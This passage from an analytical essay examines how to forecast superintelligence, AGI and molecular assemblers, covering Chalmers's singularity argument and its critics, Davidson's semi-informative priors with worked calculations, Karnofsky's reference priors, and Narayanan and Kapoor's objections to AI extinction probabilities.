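David Chalmers tried to give one. In *The Singularity* (2010) he uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument goes:

1. Absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.
2. Absent defeaters, AI will lead to AI+ soon after.
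3. Absent defeaters, AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

Chalmers has two arguments that there will be AI. In the emulation argument, the brain is a machine, people will be able to simulate it closely before long, and a close enough simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. Some philosophers deny that the brain works like a digital computer. Chalmers replies that the artificial system need not be one either, since engineers could exploit whatever physical processes the brain uses. His support for the timing is weaker and relies on the absence of a known obstacle. He says that people are steadily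 getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, and that this progress does not seem to have limits.

According to the evolutionary argument, people should be able to produce human-level intelligence much faster than evolution did, because people have foresight and evolution had none. But evolution may have needed extraordinary luck. Anyone who asks how likely intelligence was to evolve must live on a planet where it did, even if that happens on only one planet in a trillion, so our own existence is poor evidence that it was easy. Answering his critics two years later in *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role because of this worry and doubts about how much of evolution's complexity people could reproduce. He relied mainly on emulation instead. He roughly estimated that it would take until the end of this century to simulate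 individual brain cells and their connections well, another century for the remaining structure, and a third for the body and its surroundings, though he said these estimates were not science.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard an early version of Chalmers's argument in 2009 and criticized it on his blog, Rationally Speaking. When someone asked what counted as a defeater, Chalmers seemed to Pigliucci to include any human or natural obstacle. The argument would then show only that there will be superintelligence unless something prevents it. Pigliucci also accused Chalmers of shifting the burden of proof by asking why AI+ should be impossible, when it was up to him to give positive reasons to expect it.

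The published paper largely answers the charge of emptiness. Chalmers defines a defeater as something that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a ban on the research and a general loss of interest. He says explicitly that not everything that could prevent superintelligence counts as a defeater, because otherwise the conclusion would be nearly trivial. If people turn out to lack the capacity altogether, that makes one of his premises false and is not a defeater. He admits that the distinction is sometimes unclear, since a shortage of resources could count as either a defeater or a lack of capacity.

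Pigliucci was right, however, that the phrase "absent defeaters" leaves a forecast incomplete, because the forecaster must also estimate the chance that there will be no defeater. Someone who is 80% confident that AI will arrive absent defeaters, and thinks there is a 50% chance of no defeater, should give its arrival a probability of only 40%. Chalmers regards defeaters, especially a decision not to build such systems, as the most serious threat to his conclusion. Later progress has undercut Pigliucci's confidence. He wrote that AI research had little to show after decades of attempts, and sixteen years later AI systems reached gold level at the Olympiad.

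### Whether growth would continue

Chalmers separately discusses what he calls structural obstacles, which would mean that there is no capacity for ever greater intelligence. Humans might already be close to the greatest intelligence possible, they might be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves, or each generation of machines might improve on the last by less and less.

Chalmers takes diminishing returns most seriously. If every generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than its predecessor, a hundredfold improvement takes 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. The argument therefore depends on his "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supports it with the example of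 Alan Turing, suggesting that Turing's design ability was only slightly greater than an average person's, but that this was enough for him to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) considers this evidence much too weak. He argues that one case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that progress would stay fast through many rounds of self-improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so the example doesn't link intelligence to design ability as Chalmers's argument requires.

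Thorstad is willing to grant human-level AI for the sake of argument. His target is the enormous growth that is supposed to follow, and he says directly that showing such growth to be physically possible, or not ruled out by the evidence, is not enough. A claim this unusual starts with a low prior and needs strong evidence. He also gives reasons to expect growth to slow:

- Good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved over forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and less than one in the 2000s.
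- A single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a computation without limit and cannot speed up the rest, the whole runs at most ten times faster.
- Energy, money and the size of atoms limit hardware.
- Exponential increases in computing power have tended to bring only linear gains in tasks such as chess and weather prediction.

These are good reasons to reject a default assumption of explosive growth, but they don't show that growth would fizzle out. As Thorstad notes, some models of an intelligence explosion already include the growing difficulty of research. In these models, the outcome depends on whether research effort grows faster than the problems get harder, and AI systems that do research add to that effort. Epoch AI, which has studied the question empirically, judged in 2026 that AI could quite plausibly improve very rapidly after AI research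 is automated, and that bottlenecks did not clearly seem strong enough to prevent this.

Chalmers had conceded in his reply that he had no conclusive argument that AI++ is even possible, and that his case might depend largely on the proportionality thesis. He still thought it would be very surprising if evolution had come close to the limits of intelligence. He also argued that speed alone could make machines far more capable than people. A being that could do in one second what hundreds of Manhattan Project scientists did in five years would be far beyond us even if its reasoning were no better than theirs.

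The same reply contains a parody that an audience member in Berkeley suggested to Chalmers. It supposes a "superteacher" who is better than any existing teacher. Since teachers are also taught, the superteacher could produce even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people expect this, although no law of physics rules it out and the steps closely resemble those of the original argument. Chalmers suggests that teaching may run into the limits of the pupils' brains, while AI design may not face such a limit. He may well be right, but his answer relies on a specific difference between the two processes, which is the kind of evidence a forecaster needs.

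### Many routes to one goal

Optimists also accuse sceptics of miscalculating the odds. Gwern argues in *Technology Forecasting* that critics tend to pick one way of building a technology, find a difficult step in it, and conclude that the technology will never arrive. They treat the goal as conjunctive, meaning that every step has to work, but Gwern argues that most technological goals are disjunctive, meaning that any one of many routes would do. A critic of the Wright brothers could have proved that their methods would never reproduce bird flight, and people would still have flown. The Manhattan Project pursued several difficult ways of producing bomb material at the same time and needed only one to succeed.

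If four necessary steps each have a 10% chance of success and are independent, the chance that all four succeed is 1 in 10,000. With five independent routes that each have a 10% chance, there is a 41% chance that at least one works.

Apparent proofs of impossibility often fail because somebody finds a method the proof didn't cover. Feynman noted that a theorem limiting the sharpness of electron microscopes applied only to lenses with steady, symmetrical fields. He asked, "Why must the field be symmetrical?" In the 1990s physicists got around the limit by adding correcting lenses that lacked this symmetry.

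Gwern accepts that the pessimistic calculation is sometimes correct. No route leads to a goal that breaks the laws of thermodynamics, and some technologies require a step that could be done in only one way. His example of such a technology is breeding embryos over many generations in a laboratory, which depends on turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again. He expected scientists to synthesise whole human genomes sooner, because they can join the chemical units of DNA by several competing methods.

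The 41% figure holds only if the routes are independent. If all five depend on the same unproven step, and that step has a 10% chance, the overall chance cannot exceed 10%. This is a concern with the assembler. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, describes one approach in which proteins assemble themselves into molecular machines in a liquid, and another in which a microscope's tip places atoms in a cold vacuum. But he regards the first mainly as a step towards the second. *Nanosystems* also plans backwards from the final machine through softer and simpler ones that could help to build it. Routes that start separately but share the hardest step should raise the overall probability much less than routes that stay separate to the end.

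The number of routes to a goal also depends on how precisely someone has defined it. A comment on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* suggests that a very capable AI would find a better route than Drexler's, and considers synthetic biology and robotic factories as alternatives. Such alternatives may be a good reason to expect the AI to have great physical power, but they are no reason to expect a device that bonds each part of an object in its planned place. They could even be a reason to doubt it, since people seldom finish a difficult machine after something else has met the need. Feynman joked that by the time physicists could put atoms wherever a chemist wanted, chemists would have learned to make anything without their help.

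### From permitted to built by a date

Feynman ended his talk by offering two $1,000 prizes, one for a working electric motor that would fit in a cube one sixty-fourth of an inch across and one for shrinking a page of text to 1/25,000 of its size. He was one of the best physicists of the century, and he thought both tasks were fairly easy and expected the prizes to be won soon. An engineer, William McLellan, won the first within a year, but nobody won the second until 1985, even though both tasks had been physically possible all along.

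The assembler has gone unbuilt for longer. Rintamaki found the mathematics of *Nanosystems* sound enough to be interesting, but could find only a handful of relevant experiments since its publication in 1992. He lists five milestones: using mechanical force to make chosen chemical bonds, building a three-dimensional structure that way, then a motor, then an assembler, and finally an object large enough to see. As of 2024, he credited experimenters with the first. He attributes part of the delay to American nanotechnology funding, which went almost entirely to other kinds of work, and to the many scientists who came to regard Drexler's programme as pseudoscience. The slow progress is therefore weaker evidence of a physical obstacle than it looks. It should still lower the probability of an assembler by a particular year, because neglect also delays development.

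Exploratory engineers usually aim to show only that people could build a machine if they had the proper tools. A forecaster estimating whether the machine will be built by a certain date needs at least the narrower sense of "buildable" that Freitas and Merkle describe, in which the tools are foreseeable extensions of current ones.

Even a guarantee of eventual success would leave the date wide open. Suppose everyone is certain that people will build an assembler one day. Assume also that the chance of success is the same every year, with an average wait of W years. The probability of success within the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 is then

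1 − e^(−24/W)

With an average wait of 100 years, this probability is 21%. With 1,000 years it is 2.4%, and with 10,000 years it is 0.24%. The laws of physics are the same in all three cases. To choose between these waiting times, a forecaster needs to know about the tools, money and people working on the problem, or how long similar inventions have taken.

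## The view that past technologies should set the starting probability

Forecasters can estimate the chance that a machine will be built even if they know little about how it would work. They start from the rate at which similar efforts succeed, then adjust it for the years in which people have tried and failed to build this one. The most thorough attempt, from 2021, concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any mental task as well as a human can, at no greater cost.

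### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an observer who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of the last N days. How probable is it that the sun will rise tomorrow? Laplace assumed that it rises each day with the same unknown probability p. He treated every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start, and revised this with Bayes' rule as the sunrises accumulated. In general, after S successes in N trials, his rule gives the next trial a probability of success of

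(S + 1) / (N + 2)

The observer who has seen N sunrises therefore expects another with probability (N + 1)/(N + 2). The added 1 and 2 have the same effect as putting two imaginary days before the record began, one with a sunrise and one without, so the probability never reaches 0 or 1.

For a machine that nobody has built, every year so far counts as a failure. Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a study for Open Philanthropy, first applied Laplace's rule to AGI without changing it. He counted from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, to the end of 2020. That makes 64 failures, so the chance of success in 2021 was 1 in 66. The chance of failing in all sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 was

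65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

or about 80%. This left a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson thought this figure was too high because the rule's starting probability is far too high. Before any trials, S and N are both 0, and the formula gives 1/2. By this rule, the Dartmouth researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. Anyone in 1956 could have known that ambitious research seldom succeeds so fast. Similarly, the rule gives a new building that has stood for a month a roughly even chance of coming down within another month, although most buildings last for decades.

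The answer also depends on what the forecaster counts as a trial. If each trial lasts two years instead of one, the chance of AGI in the first decade drops from 91% to 83%, and if each lasts a month, it rises to 99%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, describe two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gives the next decade a 1 in 3 chance of an earthquake. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 10 in 21. Their forecasts differ despite the same data because each gave an earthquake a 50% chance in the first trial, which lasted a decade for one and a year for the other.

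Sevilla and Erdil propose a formula that avoids this problem. After T years without a success, the chance of a further t years without one is T/(T + t), whatever the unit of time. For AGI, with T = 64 and t = 16, this is 64/80, which again leaves a 20% chance of success by 2036. The formula is still optimistic, and Sevilla and Erdil warn against using it when there was good reason from the start to expect a long wait.

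The forecaster Nuño Sempere defended Laplace's rule in the online discussion of Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021). He pointed out that after several decades of failure, it hardly matters whether one counts in days or years. Davidson agreed, but replied that this is true only after so much time has passed that the rule would have led people to expect AGI already.

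### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson solved this by turning four of Laplace's fixed assumptions into choices. The most important is the first-trial probability, the chance of success on the first attempt, which he writes as 1/X. Laplace's rule sets X at 2, but a forecaster who expects a hard problem can set it at 300 or 1,000.

The number of virtual successes, v, controls how quickly failures change the forecaster's mind. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

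1 / (X + n/v)

If the first-trial probability is 1/100 and the first 50 trials fail, one virtual success gives a probability of 1/150 for the next trial. A tenth of a virtual success gives 1/600, a drop Davidson found excessive because 50 failures are not very surprising when the chance of success is around 1/100. Ten virtual successes give 1/105, which he thought was too small a drop. He preferred using between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes, and mostly used 1.

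With one virtual success the arithmetic is easy. The next trial fails with probability (X − 1 + n)/(X + n), the one after it with probability (X + n)/(X + n + 1), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together, each numerator cancels the denominator before it. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of success at some point in the next m trials:

m / (X − 1 + n + m)

For X = 300, with 64 failures and 16 years to go, this is 16/379, or 4.2%. Laplace's X of 2 gives 16/81, the same 20% as before. When n is 0, the chance of success reaches 50% after X − 1 trials, so a forecaster who chooses a starting probability of 1/300 thinks the work has a 50% chance of taking more than 299 years.

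The third input is the date from which failures count. Davidson usually chose 1956, but he also tried 2000, roughly when $1 billion could first buy a computer about as powerful as a human brain. One could also argue for starting in 5000 BC, because people have wanted to automate their work since civilisation began. Counting every year since then equally reduces the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%. But people made much less technical progress in a Bronze Age year than in a recent one. When Davidson weighted the years by population, economic growth or technical progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern years. With X = 300, this weighting gave a chance of about 3% for AGI by 2036.

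The last input is the definition of a trial, which need not be a year. Davidson also counted each 1% increase in the total years of work ever done by AI researchers as a trial. He used percentages because he didn't know the order of magnitude of the effort required. Publications on AI had been growing by about 11% a year, while the American research workforce as a whole had grown by 4.3% a year, so trials in AI were happening about two and a half times as fast as in a typical field. The 64 failures therefore become about 160, the next 16 trials become about 40, and with X = 300 the formula gives 40/499, or 8%.

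His third definition of a trial was a 1% increase in the most computation anyone had used to develop a single AI system. In 2020 the record was set by OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which took about $4.6 million of computing. Davidson considered scenarios in which the largest project by 2036 would spend $100 million or $100 billion. Since computing was also getting cheaper, both implied many trials in a short time. His central estimate under this definition was about 15%, partly because he gave half the weight to a late start date.

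### Why past failure hardly lowers a low probability

People sometimes argue that AGI must be far away because researchers have tried for decades without success. The formula shows how much this record should lower a forecaster's estimate, given the probability they started with.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in 16 years if no one had yet tried | Chance after 64 years of failure |
|---|---|---|
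| 1/2 | 94% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Sixty-four years without AGI greatly lowers the forecast of someone who started with Laplace's rule, which gave that outcome less than a 2% chance. It barely changes the forecast of a sceptic who started at 1/300, because they already thought there was an 82% chance that AGI wouldn't arrive in that time.

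Past failure therefore mainly limits how high a forecast can go. With one virtual success and a 1956 start, no first-trial probability can produce more than a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. The model sets no similar lower limit, but past failure alone does not justify a very low forecast. To get down to 1% on yearly trials, a forecaster needs a first-trial probability of about 1 in 1,500. That person must have believed in 1956 that AGI would probably take about 1,500 years, or else have evidence that the model leaves out.

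### Four sets of past cases

Since the result depends so heavily on X, Davidson tried to estimate it from four reference classes.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability | Davidson's view of its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Eleven past successes, with a median time of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most informative |
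| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | The total number of successes must stay realistic | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Weakly informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 unsolved conjectures solved each year | About 1/170 | Least informative |

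The cautious estimate in the first row comes from giving a serious field a 25% chance of reaching one of its central goals within a century. Putting m = 100 and X = 300 into the formula gives 100/399, which is 25%. The third row is an upper limit because AGI would transform work and society, so it cannot be more probable than a transformation of that kind. The conjectures have the best data, collected by the research group AI Impacts, but proving a theorem is not much like building a general-purpose machine. The class that most resembles AGI has only eleven members, and Davidson chose them from the successes.

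He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. He called all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

For his overall estimate, Davidson gave 30% of the initial weight to each definition of a trial and 10% to the possibility that AGI cannot be built at all. He then used Bayes' rule to reduce the weight of any version under which AGI would probably have been built by 2020. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low estimate for 2036 was 1%, with X at 1,000 and no weight on computing. His high estimate was 18%, with X at 100, mostly late start dates and very heavy spending on computing.

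If forecasters allow that AGI may be impossible, those who initially expect it to be harder can end up giving it a better chance. Suppose a forecaster assigns a 20% probability in 1956 to AGI being impossible and applies Laplace's rule to the other 80%. By 2020, the long failure has raised the probability of impossibility to over 90%, leaving less than a 2% chance of AGI by 2036. If the forecaster instead starts with a 1/100 chance of success in the first year, rather than Laplace's 1/2, the probability of impossibility rises only to 29% and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%. With the lower starting chance, the failure is less surprising and so is weaker evidence that AGI is impossible.

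### Checking the total number of successes

A reader of Davidson's forum post commented that the same prior should apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and treatments that outpace ageing. Davidson agreed that the method could apply to technologies other than AGI. But a forecaster who applies it to many technologies might give each a modest-looking probability without noticing that the probabilities together imply far more breakthroughs than ever happen.

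The second reference class guards against this. The expected number of successes is the sum of the individual probabilities, whether or not the technologies depend on one another. Davidson supposed that scientists in 2020 were trying to build ten transformative technologies, and he expected fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in a decade. If researchers had already worked on each for 64 years, setting X = 100 gives each a 5.8% chance of arriving in the next ten years, so the expected total is 0.58, slightly above his limit. With X = 300, the total is 0.27. Laplace's rule gives 1.3, and for ten projects that had only just begun, it would give the absurd result of about nine successes in the first decade.

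Davidson put little trust in the exact limits this check produced, because it is hard to decide which projects belong on the list and how many successes would be realistic. The check is still a good test of a long list of speculative AI capabilities. A person who gives 200 of them a 5% chance each by 2036 is predicting that ten, on average, will exist by then, and should be prepared to defend that total as well as the individual figures.

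If none of the capabilities arrive, this check alone doesn't prove the forecast wrong. If all 200 depended on the same advance, there might be a 95% chance of getting none and a 5% chance of getting all of them, and the expected number would still be ten.

### Karnofsky on forecasts that sound too wild

Many people reject forecasts of powerful AI before looking at the details because the consequences sound too extreme. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, admitted in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) that he had first reacted this way. He wanted to know how strong the evidence for such a forecast had to be.

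Karnofsky answered that "too wild" is usually shorthand for a simple comparison that makes the claim look improbable, and that the sceptic should spell out that comparison. If a founder says a new company will be the next Google, the sceptic can compare it with the huge number of start-ups that never come close, which gives a prior. The founder can then try to show how this company is different, and both sides know roughly how strong the evidence must be.

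His own forecast was for AI that could automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He gave it more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He also gave a 15–30% chance that this century would prove to be the most important in history, in one sense or another. He tested these claims against four priors.

One was that any given century is unlikely to be the most important. If there are between 1,000 and 100,000 human centuries, each has a prior chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, and if civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is less than 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky replied that the present century is plainly unusual. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, computers are less than a century old, and people alive now may be among the earliest humans who will ever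 live. He thought these facts raised the prior to about 1 in 1,000, still roughly a hundred times lower than his claim required.

Davidson's model gave another prior of 8% by 2036, about 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky considered these figures not much lower than his own. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, going from 8% to 10% requires a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. Going from 13% to 50% requires about 7, and going from 20% to two-thirds requires 8. These ratios are moderate, and a few independent pieces of evidence could supply them. By contrast, raising the chance of a most important century from 1 in 1,000 to 15% requires a ratio of about 180.

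The other two priors came from economic history and from past predictions about AI. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, while Karnofsky thought the AI he described might bring growth of 100% a year or more. He accepted this contrast as a reason to doubt very early dates, but noted that growth had mostly accelerated over the longer run of history. One projection of that trend implied explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He also cited a review that found excessive optimism about human-level AI mostly between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts predicted it would arrive in the medium term, so they had not constantly raised false alarms.

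Karnofsky disclosed that three of these four priors rested on Open Philanthropy's own studies. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a later check of his reasoning, found that his forecasts could reasonably be drawn from those studies but suggested that he consider other sources too.

Karnofsky was right to ask sceptics for a specific prior, since nobody can say what evidence would overcome a mere feeling that a claim is wild. But his priors apply to different claims. Evidence that AGI will arrive soon might meet the modest requirement implied by Davidson's model and still fall far short of showing that this is the most important century.

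### Objections to the method

The choice of reference classes is the obvious weakness. Davidson's reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. People have achieved very few of these, so this class would support a much lower probability. Davidson argued that AGI differs from the philosopher's stone in ways his inputs can represent. A serious scientific field is trying to build AGI, most experts think it feasible in principle, and humans show that general intelligence can exist. Alchemists also started far earlier, and hardly anyone still works on their problem.

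These are good reasons to rate AGI above alchemy, but they don't determine how far above. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to the model, says that the choice of classes makes a very large difference to the conclusions. The guide also gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%, but his figure was 1/300. Using 4% would raise the yearly-trial forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 15%. Some critics deny that AI has any usable reference class.

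Davidson's main class also has a selection problem, because all eleven technologies in it succeeded. Their median time to success, 75 years, doesn't account for fields that failed. Taken at face value, the median implies an X of 76 and a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. If, to take an invented ratio, three fields had failed for every one that succeeded, only one field in eight would have reached its goal within 75 years. That would imply an X of 526 and reduce the chance to 2.6%. Davidson tried to allow for the missing failures with his cautious estimate of 1/300, but he had no count of them.

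Sempere raised a different worry, that Davidson had used the same evidence twice. People may call AGI "highly ambitious" only because 65 years of work have failed to produce it. If so, a forecaster who lowers the first-trial probability because AGI is ambitious, and lowers the forecast again for the years of failure, counts the failure twice. Davidson replied that a machine able to do almost all human work would have looked ambitious even in 1956, but he conceded that knowing about the failure might have influenced his range, which would make it too low. Sempere also quoted the Dartmouth proposal, which proposed that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer. This is weak support for Laplace's 50%, because the proposal promised progress on one or more problems, not a complete solution.

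The most basic objection is that invention doesn't work like repeated throws of a die. An inventor in ancient Greece had no chance of making an electric light, however many times he tried. It became possible only after others had learned to produce and control electricity. Most inventions have no clear first trial, and their probability changes as people solve the earlier problems.

Davidson accepted that a constant chance of success was unrealistic. One remedy is to start counting later, from when success became conceivable. He also built a version in which researchers must complete several independent tasks, choosing its inputs so that the chance of AGI within the first hundred years stayed at 25%. The probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two tasks, and to 6.9% with a hundred. It rose because requiring more tasks made early success less likely, so more of the 25% fell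 in later decades.

This reply works only for someone who has no idea how many tasks remain. Davidson also calculated the chance of completing all remaining tasks by 2036 if they are independent and known to be unsolved after 64 years. Even with Laplace's generous prior for each task, the chance is 20% with one task left, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. Independence is a harsh assumption, since solving one problem often helps with the next. Still, the calculation means that someone who can list the missing steps should not use a model that ignores them. For the assembler, Rintamaki had credited experimenters with only the first of five milestones.

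### The Olympiad and the assembler

The Olympiad example shows how much a forecast can depend on evidence that the model excludes. If a forecaster at the start of 2022 had counted failures from 1956, with X = 300, the chance of an AI winning gold by the end of 2025 would have been 1.1%. Laplace's rule would have given 5.7%, and no first-trial probability could have raised the answer above 5.8%. Christiano gave 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. One could defend a higher figure by counting failures only from about 2019, since hardly anyone was aiming at the Olympiad before then. With three failures and four years to go, Laplace's rule gives 50%, but X = 300 still gives only 1.3%. The right X is presumably much smaller for winning a school competition than for AGI, but Davidson admitted that judgements of this kind may not adjust well when the goal changes.

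For the assembler, suppose that serious effort began with *Nanosystems* in 1992. Counting each year as one trial, that gives 34 failures by the end of 2026 and 24 more trials by the end of 2050. With X = 300 and a normal research field, the chance of success by 2050 would be 6.7%. But few people have worked on the assembler. If the effort has been, and remains, a tenth of a normal field's, the 34 failures count as 3.4 and the 24 future trials as 2.4, and the probability falls to 0.8%. With the same reduced effort and X = 3,000, Davidson's lower bound for serious fields, the probability is 0.08%.

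These figures assume that an assembler is feasible. A forecaster who gives that a 50% chance should roughly halve them, then reduce them again because an AI must also produce the design. The figures could also be too low if AI systems take over much of the research, because many trials' worth of work might then fit into a few years. Using the reference class at least replaces a vague "possible" with a probability of around 1 in 250 to 1 in 2,500, which depends mostly on X and on how hard people try.

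### The 2021 prior and the forecasts of 2026

Davidson designed his prior for an imaginary person who went into isolation in 1956. Each year this person learns how many people work on AI, how much computing they use and that AGI has not arrived, but hears nothing about what the systems can do. Davidson expected readers to add that evidence afterwards. In 2021 he thought this evidence would lower the near-term figures, because AI systems were then so far from AGI. Assuming no AGI by the end of 2025 lowered his central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

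By late 2026, the evidence Davidson had left out pointed to a higher probability. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave "minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reported that his co-founder Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, using a stricter definition that requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. Both men lead an AI company, so they don't represent all forecasters, and Legg's "minimal" version may be easier to reach than Davidson's. With yearly trials and X = 300, the chance of AGI in 2027 alone is 1 in 370. Raising that to 65% takes a likelihood ratio of nearly 700, and almost all of it has to come from what AI systems have done since 1956 and how fast they are improving.

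## The view that no single probability should be given

Well-informed forecasters can study the same evidence about AI and still give probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred. Some researchers conclude that nobody should give a single probability in such cases. A few of them would give a range instead, while others would give no probabilities and say only which outcomes are possible.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on extinction forecasts

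In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) object to governments using estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. A government that restricts what people do, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, owes the public an explanation, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a bare probability can't provide one. If they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for the evidence.

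Insurers can estimate the probability of a car accident from past accidents, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened before. Some people have suggested using other events for comparison, such as the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor think these cases provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

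A forecaster could also calculate the probability from a trusted theory, as scientists can for asteroid impacts. They can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and use data from nuclear weapons tests to help estimate how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology will progress and how governments will respond.

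That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the upper-quartile estimate among AI experts was at least a hundred times the lower-quartile estimate among superforecasters.

Narayanan and Kapoor are arguing about what can justify a policy, and they don't mind if academics or companies make such forecasts for their own purposes. A blogger at Planned Obsolescence, who is much more worried about extinction than they are, has some sympathy with this. She or he compares science with a court, which excludes rumours about a defendant even though an ideal reasoner would give them some weight. Strict rules of evidence help people with different priors to agree, but slowly. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, and scientists took about eighty years to reach even a rough consensus.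 The blogger fears that AI is moving too fast for such rules. Someone who only wants to know what to expect, however, has no reason to ignore weak evidence.

### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why relying on forecasters with good track records would not help governments with very unlikely events. Two forecasters, F and G, predict different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one in a million chance. They ask how many forecasts each would have to make before there was a 95% chance that F had the better score.

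The number of forecasts needed depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

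The numbers are so large because F and G differ on only 1% of events, and only slightly on those. With the logarithmic score, F's advantage averages about 0.000025 points per forecast, while luck typically moves the score on a single forecast by about 0.3 points. The effect of luck on the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so it takes about 160 million forecasts to make that effect as small as F's advantage. With the Brier score, the advantage is only about 0.0000003 points.

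Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating very unlikely events, because much of the luck comes from F and G answering different questions. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either score. A test using only unlikely events would work better still. Suppose someone gives 300 independent technologies a 1% chance each of arriving within ten years, and none arrives. If the forecasts were right, that result had only a 5% chance of happening. Nobody can run this test on human extinction, but it is feasible for speculative technologies.

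Giving every speculative technology "at least 1%" is bad for planning, though it can seem modest. Across 1,000 technologies, it implies at least ten arrivals on average. For an assembler by 2050, reference classes suggested a chance between about 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 250, so rounding up to 1% multiplies the estimate by between 2.5 and 25 without any new evidence. A forecaster with this habit would also keep reporting 1% after an experiment that should have cut the estimate by a factor of ten. Their record could still be excellent over a lifetime, because most scored questions concern likelier events.

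Scoring rules punish giving an unlikely event too low a probability much more visibly than giving it too high a one. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of 0 for something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages unsure forecasters to report the higher end of their range. Those forecasters are partly right. Someone who gives equal weight to 1% and 1 in 10,000 should report the average, about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure but about fifty times the lower one. Rounding it up to 1% would be a mistake.

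### Milestones and the case for numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor are more favourable to forecasts of AI milestones, such as results on a particular test or effects on the economy. These are common enough for a good forecasting record to be informative, but it is hard to find milestones that are both clear and important. On Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions, forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would reach parity with human intelligence before 2040. The question defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought such results meant little for policy.

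Olympiad gold is a clear milestone of this kind, so forecasters who did well on it and on similar questions have earned some trust about the next such milestone. The assembler is a harder case because, although people could check whether someone had built one, success at predicting AI test scores is weak evidence of skill at predicting chemistry.

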